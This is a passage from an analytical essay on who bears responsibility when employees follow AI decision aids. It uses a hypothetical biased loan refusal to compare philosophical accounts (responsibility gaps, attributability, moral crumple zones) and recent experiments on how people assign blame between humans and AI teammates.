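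The survey did not measure accountability, which is its most important gap for employees who have to defend a system's decisions. Zhang and colleagues argue that people worry because they remain responsible for work they no longer do, but they did not ask respondents how responsible they were or what would happen to them if the AI made a mistake. The survey also covered AI tools in general, including those that write drafts or code, rather than decision aids in particular.

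The bank's newcomers give some reason to think accountability matters. They depended on CleverLoan completely, yet they described it as a relief, perhaps because they could pass responsibility for a refusal to the system. The recruiting director's colleagues, who had to defend any departure from the recommendation, might also find it less stressful to agree. To test whether accountability causes the worry, researchers could give two groups the same aid and tell only one that it will have to justify the aid's recommendations to a customer the next morning.

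## Who is responsible when the system's recommendation is followed

Philosophers and organisational researchers disagree about who deserves blame for an aid's mistakes, and some argue that in certain cases nobody does. Employees may worry about these mistakes without deserving blame for them. The arguments are easiest to compare by applying them to one hypothetical case.

### The nurse's application

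A nurse asks her bank for a loan of 10,000. She returned to work eight months ago after a year of parental leave, and her income comfortably covers the payments. The bank's decision aid shows "Reject" without giving a reason. The loan officer could override it by writing a justification, but she has only a few minutes for each file, and nobody has trained her on the system. She follows the recommendation, and the nurse gets a rejection letter with the officer's name on it.

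A year later the bank reviews its records. Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the aid had recommended refusing 30% of those who had recently taken parental leave and 12% of everyone else. Almost all of those who had taken leave were women. The vendor had trained the model to predict what the bank's officers would decide, and for years those officers had been wary of lending to young mothers.

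The nurse complains and gets three replies, all of them true. The officer says she followed the system. The vendor points to a contract under which the tool only advises and the bank decides. The managers who chose the tool say their officers were always free to override it.

### Control and knowledge

It is usually fair to blame a person for an action only if she controlled it and knew the relevant facts. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that she must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to form a decision freely, and be able to choose among suitable alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident that she could not have avoided by acting differently.

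The officer could have overridden the aid, so she had control over this one refusal, but she had no control over the model. She could see the year of leave in the file, but not that the aid had counted it against the nurse.

She was also badly placed to find out. Suppose she handles ten applicants a year who have recently taken parental leave. At a refusal rate of 30%, she would see about three refusals. If the aid treated these applicants like everyone else, the chance of three or more refusals among ten would still be

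1 − (0.88¹⁰ + 10 × 0.12 × 0.88⁹ + 45 × 0.12² × 0.88⁸) = 0.11,

or about one in nine. Even an officer who kept count would not have had good grounds for an accusation. But if the bank had 1,000 such applicants on file, it had 300 refusals where 120 would be normal, and a difference of that size is practically never due to chance. Anyone with access to the records could have found the pattern in an afternoon.

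The officer therefore controlled the decision but did not know about the pattern. The managers, who controlled whether the bank used the tool, could easily have found out about it. Neither they nor the vendor saw the nurse's file.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is not the person's own fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, on which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. The officer helped to cause the harm, since the nurse would have got the loan if the officer had overridden the aid. Whether the officer was at fault is less clear. She could have noticed that the nurse's income covered the payments and asked why the aid advised refusal. If she should have done so, she was careless, but she would have been just as careless with any other applicant she turned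 down in this way. Discriminating against mothers is a further wrong, and she had no evidence that she was taking part in it.

### When nobody can predict the machine

Matthias argues that with some machines nobody meets the conditions for fair blame. He begins with devices that do not learn. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operator knows from a device's instructions, whether written or simply understood, how it will behave. By using it accordingly, she accepts responsibility for the results.

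Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not write the rule that kept the lift away. It could not have predicted the delay either, because the system had changed its own settings while in use. The argument runs as follows:

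1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore it is not fair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

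Matthias adds that people will keep using such machines because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that society has to deal with the resulting responsibility gap in its moral practice and its laws.

Premise 2 is open to doubt. A manager cannot predict everything her staff will do, but she may still be responsible for what follows from hiring badly or giving poor instructions. Matthias considers whether statistics could replace prediction, and replies that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out a particular error. That may be a fair point about the executive on the 34th floor, but it does not help the vendor of the lending tool. The kind of discrimination the nurse faced is a pattern across many cases, so statistics are needed to discover it. The vendor could have found it without predicting her refusal, by running the model on past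 applications and comparing the two groups.

A decision aid also differs from Matthias's machines because a person makes the final decision. Matthias considers this possibility in a footnote about a program that identifies lung cancer cells in images of tissue. A human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program was meant for places that have no expert. Matthias writes that nobody would need such machines if an expert could be present at every one.

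There is more demand for machines that work beside experts than the footnote implies. A bank that has loan officers may still want an aid, because each officer can then handle more applications. As it stands, the argument therefore does not establish a gap in the nurse's case, where the bank has put a person in the position that Matthias assumed would be empty.

But Matthias also says that human supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. The officer with 240 applications a day had time to check only 11% of them, and so could not supervise the aid's recommendations on the rest. This makes an argument about autonomous machines relevant to a decision aid. However, the officer lacked time because the bank's managers had decided how many applications each officer would get. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician cannot save a vehicle on Mars because a radio signal takes 20 minutes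 to arrive, a delay that nobody chose.

### Susan and the values in the tool

Looking for someone to blame can miss a different problem. Zeiser illustrates it with Susan, a recruiter for a large company who can offer a job to only one of many applicants. If she read the applications herself, she would aim for gender balance and diversity, though she sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. The decision would be hers because it would express what she values as a recruiter.

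Suppose Susan saves time by using an aid that ranks job applicants and recommends the promising ones. She understands the tool well in general, but she does not know exactly how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how it accounts for a commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, her choice depends partly on weightings she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which arises when values built into a tool significantly influence a decision and the person deciding has not endorsed them as her own.

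Such a gap can arise without an error. The aid may have every fact right, and the company may be delighted with its new employee, but the decision is still less Susan's than it would have been. The gap widens with the number of value judgements a user has unknowingly handed over and with the distance between the tool's values and hers.

The decision to refuse the nurse fits this description well. It reflects a low opinion of applicants who have recently taken parental leave. If the officer does not share that opinion, this part of the decision is not hers, although she may still be to blame for signing carelessly.

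Responsibility is harder to assign when an officer shares the aid's bias. Suppose a colleague also thinks young mothers are bad customers, and follows the same recommendation without knowing that the aid is biased in the same way. Zeiser cites the philosopher Zheng's idea that someone who would approve of his unconscious bias if he knew about it differs morally from someone who would not. By that test, the refusal is the colleague's own decision. But Zeiser also says that a decision expresses a person's agency only if she had actual insight into the tool's values, so accidental agreement is not enough. By this stricter test, the refusal is not the colleague's own decision either, which seems too lenient. One could reply that even if the decision was not his, his willingness to sign it still reveals something about him.

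The gap is also probably not unique to AI. A loan officer who applies a written debt limit she considers too strict also makes decisions that do not reflect her values, and organisations could hardly work if employees refused to do this. But she knows the limit, so she can tell the customer about it and argue against it in a meeting. The officer with the aid can do neither, because she does not know there is anything to argue about. Zeiser accepts that people often have to rely on others' judgements, such as scientists', and leaves open which decisions need to be a person's own. For a loan, it may be more important that someone in the room can say what the bank's values are than that the officer shares them.

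### Three remedies for the attributability gap

One remedy is to let the user endorse the tool's values, which she can do only if she can find out what they are, both in general and for each recommendation. Techniques for explaining a model's output help with part of this. They might show the officer that eight months in the current job counted heavily against the nurse, but she would still have to judge whether it should have. Zeiser quotes a similar criticism of heat maps, which highlight the parts of a medical image that most influenced a model. Doctors need to know whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on those parts, and the map does not show this. He therefore thinks it may be better, where possible, to use models simple enough for their users to understand from the start.

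Transparency helps little if the officer understands the tool's values but rejects them, so Zeiser next proposes letting her adjust those values. He draws on Gal's classification of programs into those that carry out preferences users state, those that offer a menu of preferences, and those that use data about users to predict what they want. Stated or selected preferences suit attributability best, because when the program predicts preferences, the user may again not know which values it has applied.

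This is attractive in medicine, because a patient may reasonably care more about avoiding side effects than about a small gain in survival. But if every officer in a bank sets her own weightings, the nurse's chances depend on who opens her file, and the prejudiced colleague can make the aid as harsh on mothers as he likes. The bank probably bought the aid partly to prevent this. It could let officers adjust only some of the values, but the values it fixed would again be the bank's.

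The remaining remedy is to use only descriptive aids, so that people make all the value judgements about what to do. Zeiser agrees that this removes many of the obvious problems, but he thinks it falls short because descriptions contain value judgements too, as in his example of the mole. He adds that the way people gather facts also expresses their character. An officer's character shows as much in how sure she wants to be before she refuses someone, and in how careful she is not to make things worse for a disadvantaged group, as in her opinion about debt. If she relies on the tool for the facts, she adopts its designers' standards on these matters, usually without knowing what they are.

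Suppose the nurse's bank replaces "Reject" with a suitability score of 41 out of 100, and the officer decides that 41 is too low. The score already contains the penalty for parental leave, so the nurse loses her loan for the same reason as before. But the officer now believes she weighed the case herself, and she will probably defend the refusal more firmly. In this case, a descriptive aid would hide the gap better than a prescriptive one.

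### Duties that move and duties that disappear

Zeiser analyses one person and her tool, but the nurse's officer works in an organisation that decides what her job is. Adensamer and colleagues describe three ways introducing an aid can shift responsibility inside an organisation.

Employees can end up with duties nobody has trained them for. A caseworker who used to assess individual files may now have to monitor and question a complicated system. She then has less influence on the decisions but is just as responsible for them. The nurse's officer knows how to read a payslip, but nobody taught her how a model can treat a gap in employment as a sign of risk.

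Employees can also be held responsible for results without having the power to change the system. In *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, the revised German version of their article, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022) give the lack of a right to overrule the system as a further reason why an employee cannot bear final responsibility. The nurse's loan officer can overrule the system on individual loans. But if she had discovered the model's penalty for parental leave, she could not have removed it, and it would still have affected her colleagues' customers.

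Finally, the organisation may not assign a duty to anyone, which Adensamer and colleagues call a responsibility vacuum. Managers decide to introduce the aid, developers build it, other staff fit it into the bank's procedures, and others test, secure and use it. Each group can assume that checking for discrimination is somebody else's job. At the nurse's bank, the vendor thought the bank would test the model on its own customers, and the bank thought the vendor had tested it before selling it.

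A vacuum and Matthias's gap need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. The bank can end a vacuum by assigning the test to a named person and giving her time to do it. This would not close Matthias's gap, because the person appointed still could not predict what the machine would do. A vacuum can also exist when somebody is plainly to blame, such as a director who knew that nobody was doing the test and did nothing about it.

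Adensamer and colleagues derive a principle from their account of employees' limited power: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." They conclude that an employer who tells employees to use a discriminatory system, without enabling them to understand and question it, cannot hold them accountable for the discrimination.

The principle is attractive as a claim about fairness, but it needs some qualifications. It would be false as a description, since the researchers themselves report that responsibility persists after influence is gone.

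Scope has to include what the officer could have done as well as what she did. Otherwise she could reduce her responsibility by never opening a file. It also has to include asking questions and reporting doubts to a superior. An officer who cannot change the model may still be able to report a problem with it, and if she has noticed that the aid keeps recommending that mothers be refused, she has some responsibility to do so.

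The principle also conflicts with the usual practice of holding managers accountable for their staff's decisions. Adensamer and colleagues can answer that managers who delegate a task mostly remain accountable for it. A head of lending might never see the nurse's file, but she decides on training, workloads and tests, so her scope is wide.

Finally, the principle sets a maximum for each person's responsibility but does not determine who, if anyone, is responsible for the rest. If the officer's scope covers only what she could have noticed in a few minutes, her share is limited to that, but the remainder does not automatically fall to the vendor or the managers. The researchers propose mapping out the duties in advance and built a tool called VERA to do this.

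### Many hands and the nearest human

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described part of this difficulty well before AI decision aids became common. In what he called the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it may be impossible to divide responsibility among them, even if they are clearly responsible together.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As Cooper and colleagues summarise it, she identifies four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating software errors as unavoidable bugs, blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the software industry's practice of owning programs while denying liability for them.

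All four appear at the nurse's bank. The vendor can call the penalty for parental leave a bug and rely on a contract that protects it from liability. The officer blames the computer when she says she followed the system. Earlier officers, the vendor's engineers, the managers and the officer herself all had a hand in the outcome.

Tracing the causes does not settle how to divide the blame. Suppose the nurse would have got her loan if the earlier officers had been fair, or the vendor had tested the model, or the managers had allowed more time per file, or the officer had overridden the aid. Then each of them made a difference, but each can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others. To divide the blame among them, we also have to ask whose conduct was faulty, as Feinberg's definition requires.

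When nobody asks who is responsible for a failure, the blame may go to whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control acts as a moral crumple zone by taking the blame when a technological system fails, which protects the system rather than the person.

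One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Other readings misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. The plant's management had known for weeks about trouble with a pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

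Her other main case is closer to an aid that leaves the final decision to a person. In 2009, while Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic, its speed sensors froze, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

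Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. People perform worst during the handover, but the autopilot counts as faultless, so only the pilot can have failed. The lending vendor's contract has a similar effect. If the tool only advises, then only the officer can make a bad decision, even when the tool's recommendation was bad.

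Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had spent months on the case and placed the fault with the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators tend to become crumple zones soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes.

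This suggests that the officer's position depends on how the discrimination comes to light. Attention will probably turn to the model if a review of a thousand applications reveals it, but to the officer if the nurse posts her letter online, because the officer's name is on the letter.

Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents chosen to illustrate her idea, so it does not show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Experiments are needed to test whether people generally judge this way. Her concept also does not determine who deserves the blame, since saying that the officer gets too much requires a view about how much she should get. Control is the natural standard, and by that standard the pilots and the operators deserved some of their blame, as Elish accepts in the case of Three Mile Island.

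When things go well, credit can be misplaced just as blame can when they go badly. A piece on AIhub argues that the human in a crumple zone also does the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. An officer who corrects the aid's errors all year may therefore find that her bank thinks highly of the aid and notices her work only when she misses an error.

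### The case against a gap

Many people will find it odd to suggest that nobody is responsible in the nurse's case. Managers chose the tool, the vendor configured it, and both made money from it, so they seem responsible.

This objection can answer Matthias's point about control and knowledge by looking at when the managers bought the tool. Nobody could have predicted this refusal on the day it happened, but the managers were free not to buy the tool, and they could have known that a model trained on old decisions may repeat old prejudices. They therefore controlled the risk, though not the outcome. Someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable machine cannot offer its unpredictability as an excuse.

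Matthias partly concedes this by saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. He argues in defence that there may have been no safer system to choose. That is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, but the bank had alternatives, including using a simpler model and allowing more time per file.

Elish's account of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much can depend on how a system is configured. Soon after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The safety driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down before the crash, but someone else had decided that the Volvo car's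 built-in automatic braking would be off while Uber's software was driving.

The objection is weaker when the people who chose the tool were careful. If they tested it properly and still missed something, they contributed to the harm without being at fault. Their profit from the tool is a good reason to make the bank compensate the nurse, but people can owe compensation without deserving blame. Goetze (2022) similarly accepts that there may be no human to blame for harm that an autonomous system causes, but argues that people can still be vicariously responsible for it, as one agent sometimes is for another's behaviour.

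Another way to avoid a gap is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated warfare, call this "blank check responsibility", and Zeiser mentions it as a way to have structures for blame and liability without attributability. A person who takes on a certain role agrees to answer for whatever the system does, including what she cannot foresee. The advantages are that her responsibility rests on her acceptance rather than on control, she is free to refuse the role, and the nurse knows from the start whom to approach.

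Much depends on who agrees to take responsibility for the aid's recommendations. The loan officer is a poor candidate because the aid was introduced after she took the job and she had no say in it. If she would lose her job by refusing, her agreement means little. The head of lending is a better candidate because she is paid for the responsibility and can switch the aid off. Without that power, her role would be a deliberately created moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system she can't control.

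The philosopher Kiener holds that there are too many responsible parties, not too few. This is more plausible than it may sound, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people have to share. Involving another person can add someone who is responsible without making the others less so. If the vendor should have tested the model, it is no less responsible because the managers also failed to test it. The officer can be fully responsible for not asking about a strange refusal, the managers for leaving her no time to ask, and the vendor for selling a model it had not checked.

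Even when many people are responsible, the nurse may get no answer if each of them sends her to the next. Cooper and colleagues help by separating the questions of who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The vendor could answer to the bank for its testing, the officer to her manager for how she read the file, and the bank to the nurse for the refusal as a whole. These demands are compatible, but somebody has to arrange them. If nobody does, there can be a responsibility vacuum even with many responsible people.

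### Where the views part on the loan officer

In the nurse's case, none of the views makes the officer solely responsible for the discrimination, and all of them allow blaming her for some carelessness. If the screen had shown "recent parental leave" as the main reason, the officer would have had both knowledge and control, and little defence.

The differences are clearer if the bank is more careful. Suppose the bank and the vendor tested the model for discrimination before launch and every month afterwards, and never found any. They also gave the officer training and enough time. The model updates itself, and one night it began to penalise parental leave. The next morning, after a reasonable check of the nurse's file, the officer followed the model's advice to refuse her.

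| View | The original bank | The careful bank |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias: no responsibility without control | The officer, as far as she could really check | Nobody |
| Zeiser: decisions should reflect the decider's values | The officer may have been careless, but the penalty is not her judgement | The penalty is still not her judgement |
| Adensamer and colleagues: responsibility within the scope for decision | The officer, for what she could have noticed or reported | The officer has done her part |
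| Elish: the nearest human absorbs the blame | The officer may get more than her share | The officer may get blame she does not deserve at all |
| Those who chose and configured the tool are responsible | Mainly the managers and the vendor | The managers and the vendor, for using a model that changes by itself |
| Someone accepted responsibility in advance | Whoever accepted it, probably not the officer | The same person |
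| Kiener: too many responsible parties | The officer, the managers and the vendor, each for their own failing | Possibly all three, but only in a sense that does not require a failing |

At the careful bank, nobody has obviously done anything wrong. Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap can still name someone who should explain the refusal, compensate the nurse and correct the model. Matthias could agree that society needs such a person but reply that appointing one manages the gap without closing it, because it would still be unfair to blame her. Goetze takes a position between these with vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for a harm without being treated as guilty of it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether responsibility without fault is real responsibility or a useful substitute.

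Unlike the other views, Zeiser's also applies when no harm occurs. Suppose the aid approves the nurse's loan because it gives weight to steady hospital employment, and she repays every instalment. For Zeiser, the approval is still not fully the loan officer's own if the officer never knew about that weighting. This matters to an organisation that employs loan officers for their judgement, though one that cares only about complaints could ignore it.

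The original bank is the more ordinary case. The dispute about faultless harm hardly matters there, because the bank's managers could have compared the refusal rates before the nurse applied.

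## Whom people hold responsible in experiments

Psychologists and management researchers study whom people blame after reading about an AI aid's mistake or being involved in one. Their experiments measure perceived responsibility, which may differ from a person's moral or legal responsibility.

Suppose 1,000 people read about the nurse whose bank refused her a loan, and on average they put 65% of the blame on the loan officer. The officer would then know how much blame to expect if the case became public. But the readers may not have thought about the managers who set the officer's workload, so their average doesn't settle how much blame the officer deserves, and it wouldn't bind a court. Perceived responsibility still matters, because managers discipline the staff they blame.

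Participants' answers depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Some researchers use a slider with the employee at one end and the AI at the other, so any blame that one loses goes to the other, and participants cannot blame the vendor. Others ask participants to divide 100 points among several parties, or to rate each party separately. Only separate ratings let the total blame rise, which is important if Kiener is right that several parties can be responsible without reducing each other's share.

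### Four experiments on a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people hold a bank employee more responsible for a mistake when her teammate is an AI system than when it is another person. The participants were 1,801 native English speakers from an online panel. They read about a team of two that processed loan applications. An internal investigation later found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which member had made it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about either an AI or a human teammate.

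In the first experiment, 302 people imagined being on the team themselves. In the scenario, customers had complained of discrimination, and an audit had traced the problem to their team. Participants used a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible") to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate. On average they chose 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. The difference of 7.0 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 13.5, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence.

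The other three experiments averaged the answers to three sliders, and found somewhat larger differences.

| Experiment | Mistake | Person judged | With AI | With a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified client finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
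| 3 (296 people) | Loans that clients could not repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Discrimination | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

An overview table by Nyilasy and colleagues gives a difference of 14.2 points for the falsified finances, but the averages and tests they report elsewhere fit 13.2.

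The size of the effect did not depend significantly on how serious the mistake was. Wrong file numbers only made another team work overtime, while the falsified finances led to loans that clients could not afford. In the fourth experiment, participants assigned less responsibility to themselves than to Jo, as people usually do, but having an AI teammate raised both figures by a similar amount.

Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people took more blame when they could have put it on a machine. In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate kept slightly less than half of the blame, though this was more than participants with a human colleague kept. In the third and fourth experiments, participants with an AI teammate kept more than half.

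For the falsified finances, people also disagreed much more about how to divide blame between an employee and an AI than between two human employees, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation was 22.7 points with an employee and an AI, and 10.8 with two employees. Most people who read about two employees stayed fairly close to the middle of the slider, presumably because nothing in the story distinguished one employee from the other.

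Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, since participants had no evidence against either teammate. That is reasonable for two human colleagues, but software may not be able to deserve blame. If it cannot, the AI's half belongs to the employee or to somebody the slider left out, such as the vendor. The surprising result would then be that participants gave the AI between 35 and 52 points. Some may have blamed the AI because the slider gave them no way to blame the people who built or chose it. The experiments therefore cannot establish whether the employee was a moral crumple zone.

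### Autonomy as the explanation

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how independently a teammate seems able to act. People set an AI system's instructions, training data and limits. If observers think this leaves the AI little freedom, they may hold the human teammate responsible as the one who could have questioned or changed the decision. People similarly tend to blame an employee less for following orders than for acting on her own initiative.

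In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to compare the two teammates' autonomy. They rated the employee's relative autonomy at about 71 with an AI teammate and 53 with a human one, a difference of 17.6 points in the statistical model. Each of these points went with 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying 17.6 by 0.30 gives about 5.3 points, or 44% of the AI teammate's total effect of 12.15 points on the employee's responsibility. Something other than relative autonomy must explain the other 6.8 points.

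Two other explanations had less support. The third experiment tested whether working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so that they take responsibility to show they still matter. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. In the fourth experiment, participants rated an AI teammate lower than a human one on abilities such as understanding feelings and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

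The evidence that autonomy explains how participants divided responsibility is weaker than it may look, because the researchers measured autonomy but did not vary it. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing responsibility, on similar sliders between the same two teammates. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might have rated her as more autonomous to be consistent. A better test would tell half the participants that the AI could act without approval and the other half that it could not. If autonomy is the cause, the employee should get less of the blame when the AI could act without approval.

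Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so they made no public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They did publish the data and code, and the effect appeared in all four experiments, which makes a chance result unlikely. But every story was about bank lending, and no participant had a job or a colleague at stake.

### The same documents under three labels

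Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers work to check and measured how well they checked it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said that their company listed AI agents (software that can carry out tasks with some independence) on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

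Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. All three groups received the same documents.

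The main measure of performance, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are errors) with recall (the share of all errors that the manager finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a set of documents contains 20 errors and a manager flags 10 items, 7 of which are real errors, the manager has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47.

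Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes. But among managers whose companies list AI agents on their organisation charts, the AI employee label lowered F1 by about 0.07, or 16%, from an average of 0.44 with the tool label.

These managers also divided accountability differently depending on the label. When the AI system was called a tool, they gave themselves 51 of 100 points and the system 19. Calling it an AI employee lowered their own share by about 9 points and raised the system's by about 8. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", because managers assign responsibility to something the company cannot discipline, so perceived responsibility differs from what anyone can enforce. One manager told them that for an AI's mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's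 on the technology".

The AI employee label also raised the share of these managers who asked for a second reviewer from 50% to about 72%. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. Managers in this group caught only 37% on average even with the tool label, so a request was usually the right choice. Their requests matched their performance more often with the AI employee label than with the tool label. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describing such requests as "passing the buck", but these results suggest a kinder reading.

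There are three reasons to treat the subgroup result as provisional. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that list AI agents, the subgroup had only about 187 members, or roughly 60 per label. The difference between this subgroup and the other managers was significant at the 5% level for F1, but only at the 10% level for accountability. The researchers registered the experiment and its outcomes in advance, but the March 2026 draft does not mention registering this split.

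Companies chose whether to put AI on their organisation charts, and those that did were larger, were more often in technology, and had managers who were more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues checked firm size, industry and daily use of AI, and concluded that none of these reproduced the whole pattern. Part of the pattern did appear in firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, where the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the system.

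The two groups' instructions differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, while those in the employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A sensible manager might check a new tool more carefully than an assistant she has known for six months. The tool group's instructions also made the manager herself the author, which would be a good reason for her to accept more accountability.

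### Why the press reports 18%

The March draft is marked "preliminary" on its first page. A version with the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight* followed in July 2026, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. A summary of work by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues in the Harvard Business Review article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* had by then reported an 18% drop in errors identified.

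The two percentages probably describe different measures. The 16% in the draft is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. Recall, the share of errors found, fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, or about 19%. This is close to 18%, and a small data revision or different rounding could explain the difference. The summary does not show the calculation, so this is an inference.

More seriously, the summary mentions more than 1,200 managers but omits that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Rogelberg's article also presents the effect as a result for everyone who saw the AI employee label. In the March draft, the average manager caught nearly the same share of errors under both labels.

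### How both results can be true

Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI teammate left people with more responsibility. In an experiment that differed from theirs in almost every respect, Wiles and colleagues found that some of the managers took less responsibility when the AI was an "employee".

| | Nyilasy and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | AI teammate or human teammate | AI employee or AI tool |
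| Who showed the effect | General online participants | Managers at firms that list AI agents on charts |
| Task | Judge a mistake in a story | Find errors in documents |
| Person's position | Team member | Supervisor |
| Known harm | Yes | No |
| Parties who could get blame | The two teammates | The manager, her team, the AI system, leadership and others |

The difference in the two research teams' main comparisons would be enough to explain their opposite results. Suppose a manager gives herself 60 points of responsibility when she has used an AI tool, 50 when an AI employee did the work and 40 when a human employee did it. A team comparing the AI employee with the tool would find that she takes less responsibility with the AI employee, and a team comparing the AI employee with the human would find that she takes more.

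Wiles and colleagues also compared the AI employee (ALEX-3) with the human one (Alex), which is closer to what Nyilasy and colleagues did. Managers at companies without AI agents on their charts gave themselves 3.8 points more with ALEX-3 than with Alex. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in that direction, but with a standard error of 2.7 it could easily be chance. At companies with AI agents on their charts, the estimate is about 6 points less. If this reversal is real, the effect Nyilasy and colleagues found may fade as people get used to AI with a job title. But the evidence that the two groups of managers differ is the same accountability result that was significant only at the 10% level.

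An experiment to decide between these possibilities would use the same people, the same task and all three labels. Managers would check documents drafted by an AI tool, an AI colleague or a human colleague, and the researchers would tell them they had worked with each for the same length of time. The researchers would then tell them that an error had got through and harmed a customer, and ask them to rate separately how responsible each party was, including the vendor and senior management. They would also vary whether the colleague was the manager's equal or subordinate.

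Such an experiment would need more managers from companies that list AI agents. The standard errors in the March draft imply that the points managers give themselves have a standard deviation of about 31. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference between two labels at the 5% level, researchers would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 31² / 9² ≈ 186

managers per label, about three times as many as this group probably had. To find out whether the charts themselves cause the effect, a company would also have to list its AI agents in some randomly chosen departments and not in others.

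### Responsibility when only one option is left

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the person could actually do, which neither of the other research teams did. In this preregistered experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone by watching ten short flight videos. In each video, the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. They had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all.

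The correct action was available in each of the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash, including those that looked sensible. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

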